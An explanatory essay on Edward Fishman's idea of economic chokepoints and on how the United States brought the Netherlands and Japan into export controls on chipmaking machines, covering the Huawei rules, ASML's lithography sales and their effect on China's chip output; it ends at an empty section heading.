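# Edward Fishman on allied chip controls: the Netherlands, Japan and ASML

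## Who is Edward Fishman, and why does he say chip controls depend on foreign companies?

Edward Fishman is an American scholar of economic warfare, the use of trade, finance and technology to put pressure on another state. One of his main cases is the US effort to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, out of China. The United States relies on export controls, which are legal rules that ban the sale of certain goods, software or services abroad, or require a licence for it. American firms design most of the world's AI chips, but factories in Taiwan make most of them, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States. A US ban that covers only American sellers therefore leaves much of the trade untouched.

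Fishman worked on sanctions before he wrote about chip controls. The Council on Foreign Relations' biography *Edward Fishman* says he held a series of government posts between 2011 and 2017. He was special assistant to the Treasury's under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, worked on Iran and then Russia sanctions at the State Department, served the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the Pentagon, and sat on the Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff. He later worked for two technology companies, Via and Zoox, and began teaching at Columbia University. His book *Chokepoints: American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare* (2025) recounts US economic pressure on Iran, Russia and China through the officials who devised it. He is now a senior fellow at the Council, a think tank, where he directs the Greenberg Center for Geoeconomics. He writes about chip controls as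 a historian, having left government two years before the first big measure against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei.

### What counts as a chokepoint

In Anderson and Fishman's *Chokepoints* (2025), a podcast interview with the same title as his book, Fishman defined a chokepoint as any area of the world economy that one state dominates and that has hardly any substitutes. Older embargoes needed broad international backing, warships, or both. He pointed out that the UN embargo on Iraq required a multinational naval force to patrol the Persian Gulf for 13 years. A state that controls a chokepoint can do comparable damage with a signed order because the target has few alternatives.

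A year later, in *How to Fight an Economic War*, Fishman (2026) made the definition stricter by setting three tests. One is that a single country "or coalition of close allies" must hold a dominant share of the market, meaning close to a monopoly, typically around 90%. Nvidia's share of the AI chip market, which he puts at more than 85%, is high enough. The US share of world imports, about 13%, is far too low, which he says is partly why tariffs so often fail to coerce anyone.

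The second test is that buyers cannot find a substitute in the short term. At the start of 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its medical masks from China, but American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so masks were never a chokepoint. Refined rare earths are a chokepoint because a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production. The third test is that the state that cuts off supply must hurt the target far more than itself. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman compares this with a US Geological Survey estimate that losing 30% of the supply of the rare earth neodymium would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

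He calls an advantage that fails these tests a false chokepoint, and warns that using it as a weapon merely drives customers elsewhere. The phrase about close allies matters a lot for chipmaking, because no one state dominates all the machines that a chip factory needs. His definition in the podcast had mentioned only one state.

### The legal tools

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. It can require a licence only for items that US law covers. Under the bureau's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the law covers everything inside the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. It also covers some goods that foreign companies make abroad, through two main routes.

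One is the de minimis rule. It places a foreign-made machine under US controls if controlled American content exceeds 25% of its value for most destinations, including China, or 10% for a few embargoed countries such as Iran. The maker of a $100 million machine with $20 million of controlled American parts can therefore ship it to China without US permission, at least under this rule. For some goods, though, the bureau has set the threshold at 0%, so any controlled American content brings them under US controls. These goods include certain lithography machines that the buyer will use for advanced chips, unless the exporting country has the machines on its own control list.

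The other route is the Foreign Direct Product Rule, or FDPR, which concerns how a product was made. A chip with no American parts can still fall under US law if its maker used American software or technology, or made it in a factory whose essential equipment derives from American technology.

The Entity List is the US list of foreign organisations to which companies may not sell controlled goods without a licence. A listing applies only to goods that US law already covers, so how much it hurts a Chinese company depends on the other two rules, as Huawei's case shows.

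### Huawei, 2019 and 2020

Fishman's account, in the extract from his book in The Wire China, begins in April 2019, when the British prime minister, Theresa May, approved a role for Huawei in the country's 5G mobile network. Officials in the Trump administration feared that China could use the equipment to spy on or disable the networks of American allies. Matt Pottinger, the top China expert on the National Security Council, flew to London to argue against the decision, without success. Much of the US government, including the intelligence agencies, thought the fight against Huawei was already lost.

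The next month the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States on the Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Fishman writes that the listing "hardly made a dent" in Huawei's business and backfired on American firms. Chipmakers that had invested in factories at home could no longer sell to Huawei, while competitors that had moved production abroad thrived, and suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took over orders that American companies could not fill.

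He overstates slightly when he says these foreign rivals faced no restrictions at all. The listing applied to any item subject to US law, including foreign goods with enough American content to exceed the de minimis threshold. But most of what Huawei wanted could evidently stay below that threshold, so his main point holds.

Commerce officials and lobbyists for the US chip industry then turned to the FDPR, which dates from 1959. Until 2020, it applied only when both the American technology and the finished foreign product were under national-security controls, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*. Officials now proposed a version for Huawei alone that would cover foreign-made chips if American technology was used to make them.

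This had a chance of working because almost every maker of advanced chips used American design software, intellectual property and machine tools. Fishman puts the US share of the total value in the semiconductor supply chain at 39%, against 6% for Chinese firms, with no other country close to the American figure. By the test he gives later, 39% is too small a share to make a chokepoint, since it is far below 90%. The leverage lay in particular links of the chain, where losing American products would cause a factory problems whatever the overall US share. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, Lin's guide to chip supply-chain data from around 2021, reports that American firms hold 96% of the market for chip-design software and all of the market for one kind of coating machine.

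Fishman compares the new rule with secondary sanctions on Iran, which penalise foreign companies for dealing with a target, and has called it "kind of the secondary sanctions of export controls". Under President Obama, Washington told companies around the world that they could do business with America or with Iran, but not both. The FDPR similarly made chipmakers choose between selling to Huawei and buying American technology. TSMC of Taiwan, the largest contract chipmaker in the world, had the most at stake. Huawei was its second-biggest customer after Apple and brought in more than 15% of its revenue, but TSMC could not run its factories without American software and tools.

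The comparison is imperfect, and Fishman sets out why officials were nervous. Giving up Iran is an easy decision for most companies; giving up Huawei was not. Chipmakers had less practice than banks in obeying American sanctions and more political weight at home, and China could retaliate in ways that Iran could not. At a White House meeting in May 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, argued most forcefully for going ahead. He drew on an FBI investigation which had concluded that Huawei equipment on mobile masts near military sites in the Midwest could disrupt communications about nuclear weapons. In Fishman's telling, that settled it. (Speaking in 2026, in Folkman's interview *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft*, he put more weight on anger over Covid.)

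The Commerce Department issued the rule on 15 May 2020. Its first version was narrower than Fishman's summary suggests. According to the department's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, it covered chip designs by Huawei and its listed affiliates, and chips that foreign factories made to those designs with American equipment. Factories had 120 days to ship chips they had already started making. Huawei could in principle still buy chips designed by another company from the same production line. The department closed that gap in August by extending the rule to foreign chips made with American technology in any transaction involving a listed Huawei company.

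Fishman stresses the sales that American firms had lost to competitors, but the department also gave a different motive. Its announcement focused on Huawei's use of American software to design its own chips for production overseas, and did not mention lost sales. Both explanations can be true, since the industry lobbyists in Fishman's account wanted to compete on equal terms and the department had a loophole to close.

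Britain reversed its policy on Huawei within weeks of the May rule. In January 2020 Boris Johnson's government had confirmed a limited role for the company, capped at 35% of the outer parts of the network. After the rule, the government ordered an emergency review, and in July it banned Huawei from 5G altogether. Operators had to stop buying Huawei equipment by the end of the year and remove what they had by 2027, at a cost of about £2 billion and a delay of up to three years.

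Fishman gives two causes for Britain's reversal on Huawei, the FDPR and the national security law that Beijing imposed on Hong Kong on 30 June. The British government's explanation emphasizes the first. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that the change in the American rules had made Huawei's supply chain too uncertain for Britain to vouch for the security of the company's future equipment, as Civil Service World reported in *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations also listed the rule first of two factors behind the reversal. It is hard to say what Britain would have done without the Hong Kong law. But more than a year of American persuasion had failed, and the FDPR, which never mentioned Britain, changed the technical advice on which the whole British position rested.

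When Fishman says that chip controls depend on foreign companies, he means the companies themselves, and only secondarily their governments. He worries more about whether those companies obey the controls than about whether they will replace American firms, a concern he calls "a bit of a relic" wherever Washington holds a chokepoint and will use it. He describes corporate compliance officers as the infantry of economic war. In Shirley's interview *Edward Fishman on Economic Chokepoints* (2026), he noted that banks learned to do this job after the French bank BNP Paribas paid a fine of about $9 billion in 2014, and that no technology company has paid anything comparable for breaking export controls. Chips also pass through many more suppliers and resellers than money does.

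This gets harder over time. Fishman calls the chip controls a strategy of attrition because they aim to hold down China's technological capabilities rather than win a concession and then lapse. A restriction with no end date gives everyone outside it, including Chinese firms, years to work on a replacement.

### The machines behind the chips

The FDPR stopped Huawei from using TSMC. Chinese AI chips now "are made in China" rather than at TSMC, the analyst Chris McGuire says in Schneider's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. China's supply therefore depends on how many chips its own factories can make, which depends on chipmaking equipment.

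A chip starts as a blank disc of silicon called a wafer. Deposition machines lay a thin film of material on it. Other machines coat the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto the coating. Etching machines then carve the pattern into the film, and the factory cleans the wafer and starts on the next layer. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers. A factory that lacks one kind of machine cannot make up for it with more of the others.

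The makers are few, and they sit in three countries. These are the shares that Lin gives:

| Machine | Main makers and market share, about 2021 |
|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands), 100% |
| Immersion DUV lithography | ASML, 91%; Nikon (Japan), 9% |
| Coating with light-sensitive chemicals | Screen and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 96% |
| Deposition, plasma type | Applied Materials and Lam Research (US), 91% |
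| Deposition, tube type | Kokusai and Tokyo Electron (Japan), 84% |
| Etching of conducting layers | Applied Materials and Lam Research, 84%; Hitachi and Tokyo Electron, 16% |
| Etching of insulating layers | Tokyo Electron, 60%; Lam Research, 36% |

When Fishman listed American chokepoints for Folkman, he named Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which is best known for inspection machines. The table supports him on several steps, but American firms have little presence in others, the most important of which is lithography. Etching is probably where the allies as a group are weakest, because the Chinese company AMEC already makes etching tools good enough for some of TSMC's advanced production lines, though not for the finest features.

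The wavelength of a lithography machine's light largely determines how small a pattern it can print. The smallest printable feature is proportional to the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. Immersion DUV machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and raise the numerical aperture by putting water between the lens and the wafer. EUV machines use extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of that wavelength. Only ASML has ever sold EUV machines. Each is roughly the size of a bus, and when Lin wrote, the current generation cost about $150 million apiece.

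China has never had access to EUV. The Dutch and US governments had blocked ASML from exporting it there for some years by the time Fortune (2023) reported on American pressure to add immersion machines to the ban. But a factory can use immersion machines to make finer patterns than a single exposure allows, by printing one layer in several passes, each slightly offset from the last. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is widely reported to have made 7-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones on DUV equipment. Each extra pass takes machine time and may spoil the wafer, so the factory gets fewer good chips from each machine. The number of AI chips China can make therefore depends heavily on how many immersion machines it has.

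Fishman's first test, market share, gives different results for the two technologies. One country holds the entire EUV market. The Netherlands holds about nine-tenths of the immersion DUV market, but a buyer whom ASML turns away can try Nikon, in Japan. Hoogeveen, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, therefore asked in Fortune (2021) why ASML should stop selling machines that Beijing could already buy from Japan. That objection holds unless Japan also restricts sales.

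The United States acted first anyway. In October 2022 it restricted chips and chipmaking equipment, identifying 11 types of advanced machine for which American technology had no foreign substitute. But to succeed in the long term, the policy needed other countries, "most urgently" the Netherlands and Japan, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

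It is unclear how much the Huawei precedent helps with those two. TSMC gave up a large customer because it depended on American tools and the United States could credibly threaten to withhold them. ASML buys American parts too, so the same legal rules could in principle be used on it. But most of its EUV machines go to TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and American AI companies rely on chips from those factories. If losing American technology stopped ASML from building its machines, much of the damage would fall on the United States, which is what Fishman's third test warns against. In 2020 TSMC stood between Huawei and a chokepoint that Washington controlled. ASML is itself the chokepoint, and it is unclear whether the same threat would work on it.

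## How did the United States get the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking machines?

Fishman gives the talks with the Netherlands and Japan only a few pages of *Chokepoints*, in a chapter called "Small Yard and High Fence". Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, used that phrase for strict controls on a short list of technologies. The chapter covers the effort to "continue withholding the license that ASML needed" to sell EUV machines to China, then the October 2022 controls, which the official in charge called a "down payment". Its account of the episode ends with the words "the Netherlands and Japan agreed". Fishman cites Bloomberg and Financial Times reports for that agreement. He draws on his own interviews with the officials involved for other subjects, such as the price cap on Russian oil.

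Fishman's spoken remarks add little. In Diggle and Bartholomew's *How are the US and China weaponising the global economy?* (2025), a podcast from the investment firm Aberdeen, Bartholomew mentioned the Dutch and Japanese role in chip manufacturing and asked how Washington had used the chokepoint. Fishman went from Huawei straight to October 2022, when he said the Biden administration took the FDPR and "expanded it to the entire Chinese economy". That description is too broad, because the controls applied to the whole country but covered only advanced chips and the means of making them. A Chinese factory producing 28-nanometre chips could still buy most American machines.

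Fishman has said more about how allies come to accept economic pressure in general, though he was discussing Iran. In ChinaTalk's *American Power in the Age of Economic Warfare*, he argued that other countries grudgingly went along with the Iran sanctions because Washington had a clear political goal, the nuclear deal. The chip controls have no such end point, so it is hard to say how far his argument applies to them.

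### The EUV machine that never shipped

In 2018 SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, ordered an EUV machine from ASML for about $120 million. ASML needed a Dutch export licence because EUV machines were already on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on goods with both civilian and military uses. US officials began lobbying the Dutch government almost as soon as SMIC placed the order, The Wire China reported. Several months later they also sought assurances from Japan that it would not sell next-generation lithography equipment to any Chinese company, because Canon was developing a competitor to EUV.

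Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, raised the sale with the Dutch in June 2019. A few weeks later the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited Washington, where the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, gave him an intelligence report on what would happen if China acquired the technology. In November news leaked that the Dutch government had not renewed ASML's licence. But the government did not openly refuse the sale, and in 2021 ASML was still saying that officials were processing its request. James Lewis of CSIS told the magazine that the Dutch "would have approved the license" if "left to their own devices".

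This was a fairly easy concession. ASML had more orders for EUV machines than it could fill, so it lost little by leaving one Chinese customer waiting, and the Dutch government only had to withhold a licence that the law already required. Immersion DUV machines were harder to restrict because China bought many of them and ASML needed no licence to sell them.

The idea of jointly restricting immersion machines circulated well before the Biden administration acted on it. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan all refuse licences for EUV and immersion machines bound for China.

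### Why Washington moved first

American officials sought the allies' support for months, then published the controls in October 2022 without their agreement, according to The Diplomat (2023). By contrast, when the United States imposed controls on Russia earlier that year, almost forty other governments issued restrictions of their own.

CSIS gives two reasons why the United States went ahead alone. One was speed, since Chinese chip companies were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls. The other was to show that Washington would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

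The second reason addressed a Dutch complaint. The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, while American toolmakers sold Chinese factories the equipment they used to manage without EUV. Those factories can make up for the lack of EUV by printing a layer in several passes, but this takes extra etching and deposition, and American firms sell many of the machines for both. This was a longstanding Dutch concern, according to the essay *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Dylan, who wrote it, is a former policy official at Britain's AI Security Institute and interviewed former American and Dutch officials about the talks.

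Later in October, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce responsible for export controls, said that allies had kept telling him the United States needed "skin in the game", and that with the new rules it now had some. One former official told Dylan that the controls were a "bet" on getting the Dutch to agree fairly quickly.

The bet hurt American toolmakers, Lam Research most of all. Applied Materials, Lam and KLA halted dealings with Chinese customers within days. Lam was exposed because it competes directly with Tokyo Electron, which had the larger share of the market for etching insulating layers, so a Chinese factory that lost Lam as a supplier could try Tokyo Electron. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a congressional subcommittee that US controls largely barred American firms from selling etching, deposition and cleaning tools to Chinese companies, while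 Tokyo Electron could sell them tools that did the same job.

American firms also risked facing new competitors in the longer term. In the niches they dominated, a Japanese or Dutch company would have had to spend billions of dollars on research to win a small, unprofitable share. A large Chinese market without American firms might make that investment worthwhile, and a company established there could go on to challenge them elsewhere. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the missing American equipment alone, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. Those figures are rough, but they explain why Washington cared as much about an agreement not to fill the gap as it did about lithography.

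Dylan points out that Washington would not have imposed the October controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking anyway, so they were not purely a gesture to allies.

### What held the allies back

The obvious difficulty was the loss of sales to China. China was the world's biggest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2021, when global sales reached a record $102.6 billion. In 2022 China accounted for 14% of ASML's sales and 26% of its sales of immersion machines. Much of ASML's income also goes to other European firms. In 2024 it spent €16 billion on suppliers, mostly in the Netherlands and the rest of the EU.

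Dutch ministers also objected to the Americans' methods. In November 2022 the trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said that the United States "can't simply impose such changes on us". CEPA, a transatlantic relations think tank, reported that the Dutch resented what they saw as bullying and feared that Washington was going too far in isolating China.

Both governments had to consider how China might retaliate. Tan Jian, the Chinese ambassador in The Hague, warned that China "won't just swallow this", in an interview quoted in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. Japan had a particular reason to worry about minerals. China had blocked rare earth exports to Japan during a dispute in 2010, which Fishman cites as an early case of Chinese economic warfare. Vandenbroeck writes that Beijing has also threatened Japan's access to minerals over the chip controls. The evidence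 for that threat is weaker than for the ambassador's warning, but the fear was reasonable. In July 2023, the month Japan's new rules took effect, China announced restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips.

ASML had almost no rivals in what it sold, so the United States was asking the Dutch to give up existing sales. Tokyo Electron also stood to gain new sales wherever its American competitors had to leave, and the United States was asking Japan to forgo those too.

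### The January 2023 deal

Companies from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan make about 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, as Haeck reported in *The Dutch Get Ensnared in US-China Chips Fight* (2023). The United States could not restrict that share alone.

Biden met Rutte and the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, separately in January 2023, and Sullivan concluded the talks later that month. A White House spokesman, John Kirby, declined to say whether there was a deal, according to Fortune (2023), and Rutte said his government would communicate about it only "in a very limited way". The allies wanted secrecy because they hoped it would make China less likely to retaliate. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they had not yet worked out all the details.

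The three governments have not published the text of their deal. People with knowledge of it confirmed to CSIS that the Netherlands and Japan would restrict exports of advanced lithography equipment to China, and that neither would let its companies replace the American machines that China could no longer buy. CSIS thinks the United States probably made the deal easier to reach by putting the Chinese lithography company SMEE on the Entity List in December 2022. The listing made it harder for SMEE to get the foreign parts it would need to take business from ASML and Nikon.

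Accounts differ on how willingly the allies joined. GZERO Media (2023) said at the time that both governments fundamentally agreed with the American principles. A former US official told Dylan that the Netherlands acted "because the United States was forcing them to". The official's account fits the Dutch record better. Dutch policy on China was getting tougher, but it concentrated on reducing dependence on Chinese imports, and the Dutch had needed pressure over EUV as well. Japan may have needed less persuading. Bloomberg reported on 12 December 2022, weeks before Kishida met Biden, that Japan would join.

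There is also some doubt about exactly what the Dutch had promised. Dylan concludes from his interviews that the two sides had fully agreed the timetable in advance. Yet when Washington objected to ASML's heavy shipments to China later in 2023, one of the same former officials said the commitment had been "garbled or misunderstood or not totally embraced". The understanding was unpublished, so the two sides could easily have interpreted it differently.

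### What Dutch and Japanese law allowed

The Wassenaar list does not cover immersion machines. It covers a lithography machine if it uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or if it can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they do not meet the first criterion. They do not meet the second because its formula ignores printing in several passes. Changing the list requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take three years even when nobody objects.

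Some therefore doubted whether the allies could act without new legislation, and ASML expected the Dutch parliament would have to pass a law. But the Wassenaar list does not stop a member from controlling other goods under its own law, and both governments turned out to have the powers they needed.

The Dutch government issued its controls in June 2023 under Article 9 of the EU's export control regulation, which allows national controls on grounds of public security. Earlier that year CSIS had predicted that the Dutch would use Article 4, which lets a member state require licences for unlisted goods that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. It suggested that this was one reason American officials talked so much about Chinese supercomputers and nuclear weapons. Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. Both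 governments had announced their plans in March 2023, and Japan began enforcing its rules in July and the Netherlands in September.

CSIS concluded that a lack of legal authority could not fully explain the delay. But the law did make the allied controls weaker than the American ones. The Dutch and Japanese rules listed machines, and War on the Rocks noted that neither explicitly named China as the target. The American rules could single out China and ban most sales to Chinese-owned factories in practice, because officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not do the same.

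The allies also had nothing like the Entity List for Chinese chip companies. EU countries cannot restrict exports to a particular buyer except through sanctions, and Japan's list of restricted buyers covers only those linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Kevin Wolf, a former senior US export control official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that American citizens could not support advanced chipmaking in China, even when the equipment was entirely foreign, but Dutch and Japanese engineers still could.

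The allies' controls also don't apply outside their borders, because neither country has an equivalent of the FDPR. Japan had already run into this limit in 2019, when it began requiring individual licences to export three groups of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. This was legal and defeated much of the purpose of the licence requirement.

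### The NXT:1980i

The rules on ASML's immersion machines depended on dedicated chuck overlay, which measures how far off a machine is when it lines up a new pattern with the one already on the wafer. Regulating overlay makes sense because printing a layer in several passes works only if each pass lands almost exactly in the right place.

The Dutch rule of June 2023 required a licence for deep ultraviolet machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. It covered ASML's three most advanced immersion models, the NXT:2000i, NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. The older NXT:1980i is slightly less precise, so ASML needed no Dutch licence to sell it to a Chinese factory, even one that made advanced chips.

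The United States closed that gap in October 2023 with a rule for machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. The rule set the de minimis threshold for these machines at 0%. The usual 25% threshold had evidently been too high to cover the NXT:1980i. But the rule applied only if the buyer would use the machine to make advanced chips. ASML now needed an American licence to send an NXT:1980i to a Chinese factory making 14-nanometre chips, but not to one making 28-nanometre chips.

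Washington had now done what Schreinemacher said it could not simply do. Dylan suggests that the rule still helped the Dutch government, which could tell Beijing that the Americans had left it no choice.

In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for machines in the same range, from 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. The American rule made an exception for machines that the exporting country controlled itself, so it ceased to apply to the NXT:1980i. For sales to China, the requirements had changed as follows:

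| Period | NXT:2000i and newer | NXT:1980i |
|---|---|---|
| Before September 2023 | No licence | No licence |
| From September 2023 | Dutch licence | No licence |
| From the US rule of October 2023 | Dutch licence | US licence, for advanced chip factories only |
| From September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

The last change also widened the licence requirement, because the Dutch rule depends on the machine and not on what the buyer makes with it. ASML now needed a licence even to supply a factory producing older chips, though Dutch officials would decide whether to grant it.

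### New demands in 2024

In March 2024 the United States reportedly asked Japan to widen its restrictions on chipmaking equipment, and it was also pressing the Dutch to stop ASML from servicing machines already in China, according to Fortune (2024). Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a ban on servicing would affect equipment that Chinese factories had bought years earlier. The servicing request was also legally awkward, because the allies control services only when they relate to weapons of mass destruction and, unlike the United States, do not put support for advanced chipmaking in that category.

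Such negotiations took time. A guest on ChinaTalk complained that consulting so many governments left a full year between updates to the American rules, while China found loopholes and stockpiled. The next big update came on 2 December 2024, nearly 14 months after the previous one.

The United States added 140 companies to the Entity List and extended the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to foreign-made chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. The rule counted a chip as American if it was made with American machines, which, as CSIS observed, in effect meant every chip in the world. Almost any modern chipmaking tool could therefore fall under US law, wherever it was built.

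Washington left direct exports from the Netherlands and Japan to those countries' own rules. South Korea had no equivalent controls, so the new American rule covered its equipment even when a company shipped it from South Korea, though the country could hope for an exemption if it adopted matching restrictions. The Dutch and Japanese exemption did not cover re-exports, so an ASML machine sent to China from a third country now needed American permission, and a Tokyo Electron machine presumably did too.

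## How much more do the controls achieve when allies take part?

Fishman sees the chip controls as a strategy of attrition, unlike the earlier Iran sanctions, which were meant to win a concession. He told Shirley that the controls are meant to preserve the lead of the United States and its allies in technologies that matter to both economies and armies.

The controls therefore succeed if they keep Chinese chip factories further behind than they would otherwise have been, but nobody can observe how those factories would have done without the controls. Fishman has said little about how much the Dutch and Japanese rules add. The closest thing to a test is to compare machines that every supplier withholds from China with machines that only some withhold.

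### When one supplier leaves and another stays

A Chinese factory can replace Lam Research's etching machines with Tokyo Electron's. The factory needs time to adapt its process, but it can still make the chip, and Lam loses the sale. If both companies stop selling, the factory must do without or buy a worse Chinese machine.

Suppliers also lose less when they stop selling to China together. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that if China were shut out, the factories "would be built somewhere else", and that after "a temporary hiccup" the outlook for 2030 would not change much. KLA's chief executive said something similar. Both men had investors to reassure, but their reasoning is sound, because suppliers that stop together can expect to recover many of their lost sales from customers in other countries, whereas one that stops alone loses its sales to a rival.

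Both remarks appear in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The committee collected sales data from Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron, which together have 80–85% of the world market. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. This was 39% of the companies' revenue.

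The controls do not appear to have shrunk the trade, but they were never meant to stop sales of equipment for older chips, and Chinese factories were also buying early in case the rules got tighter. By July 2024 ASML's chief executive was saying that the factories had struggled to "digest" their purchases, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*.

Sales to Chinese companies on US restricted lists are a better test, because American toolmakers often need a licence for them and their foreign competitors mostly do not. Here the committee found that the non-American companies had substantially increased their revenue as Washington tightened the rules on American ones. That is what one would expect if Chinese factories were changing suppliers. The committee was arguing for wider controls, and some of its "restricted" companies were only on lists that limit investment or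 identify military links. It also found that Lam may have moved some sales from listed companies to newer Chinese ones that Washington had not yet listed, so American firms had ways to keep selling too. (The committee did not accuse any of the five of breaking the law.)

Another way was to ship from outside the United States. According to CSIS, the three big American toolmakers' sales to China were about 1.1 times US exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift abroad began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have been expanding in Singapore, and Lam's largest factory is now in Malaysia.

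Chinese toolmakers also gained, increasing their share of the world market from 1.3% in 2020 to 3.2% in 2023. Estimates of their share of the Chinese market in 2023 range from 9.6% (CSIS) to 14% (the House committee) and about 15% (the research firm Bernstein). Nearly all of that equipment was for older chips. For a Chinese factory that lost an American supplier in those years, the realistic alternative was usually Japanese or Dutch, which is the best argument for bringing the allies in.

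### The 2023 delivery window

The Dutch licence requirement for ASML's best immersion machines took effect in September 2023, eleven months after the American controls. According to Dylan, the Dutch government issued licences that month that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent China 21 DUV machines in October and 16 in November. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of immersion sales rose from 26% to 45%.

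The scale of the shipments surprised the Dutch government too. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, raised the matter with Wennink in November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month. In January 2024 the Dutch revoked the licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i. Several of the former American officials Dylan interviewed thought they should have moved sooner, including one who said "If anything we should have gone faster."

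The four-month delay for newer machines weakened the controls, but leaving the older NXT:1980 series out of the first Dutch rule probably mattered more. In 2024, after the licences had ended, China took 70% of ASML's immersion sales. Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, calculate that this was about 90 machines out of 129. Most of them belonged to the NXT:1980 series.

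China's share of ASML's sales has since fallen, to about 16% in the first half of 2026. Some of that fall is probably due to the earlier stockpiling, since a factory that bought three years' worth of machines in two years needs fewer now.

### What China can make with the machines it has

Chiu (2026) reports in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 DUV machines for advanced chipmaking. If all 37 machines from October and November 2023 were immersion models that went to advanced factories, which is unlikely, they would make up about a ninth of that number.

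SMIC was already selling 7-nanometre chips in 2022. It made them on ASML machines bought before the restrictions, without Chinese lithography tools, according to CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*. SMIC is now working on a 5-nanometre process. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that it costs 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent and that as few as 20% of the chips work.

Fedasiuk and Torres also estimate how much the 90 machines bought in 2024 could produce. A machine that never stopped could make about 2.4 million passes over a wafer in a year. A 7-nanometre chip takes more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most demanding layers need two to four passes each, so a finished wafer needs roughly 100 passes. That comes to 24,000 wafers a year per machine, or a little over two million for all 90. Their estimate of "several million" is possible if older machines do the coarser layers,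 but it looks high because the machines have to stop for maintenance.

Even two million wafers would be far more than Huawei seems to need, since each wafer holds many chips. The US government assessed that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. One outside analysis put the figure at 800,000, but Fedasiuk and Torres say most of those used silicon TSMC had made before US sanctions took effect. American companies expected to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them much more powerful than Huawei's. Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.

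Something other than the number of lithography machines must therefore be holding Huawei back. Many of the machines are presumably making ordinary chips for cars and appliances. The yield is poor, and China is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. The House committee cites a forecast that this shortage could limit Huawei to around 300,000 of its best chips in 2026. The allied controls on lithography have kept Chinese chips expensive and a few generations behind, but it is much less clear that they are what limits the quantity.

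### Who keeps the machines running

An immersion machine needs specialized maintenance about every six months, and ASML often does the work on site in China. The current rules let ASML do basic maintenance but restrict upgrades that would noticeably improve performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*.

Americans already face much tighter limits on servicing chipmaking machines in China, and the gap between American and allied rules may matter most here today. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* notes that every advanced chip China makes comes from machines already installed. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban servicing as well as new sales. Nobody outside ASML and its customers knows how quickly the machines would deteriorate without servicing. Chinese engineers have had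 years to learn from ASML's staff, and they could strip some machines for parts to keep others running.

Chiu argues that foreign servicing also helps China develop its own machines. One plausible reason is that engineers have to test a new lithography machine in a working factory, alongside all the other equipment needed to make a chip. They can't continue the test if the foreign machines around it stop working.

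### China's own lithography machines

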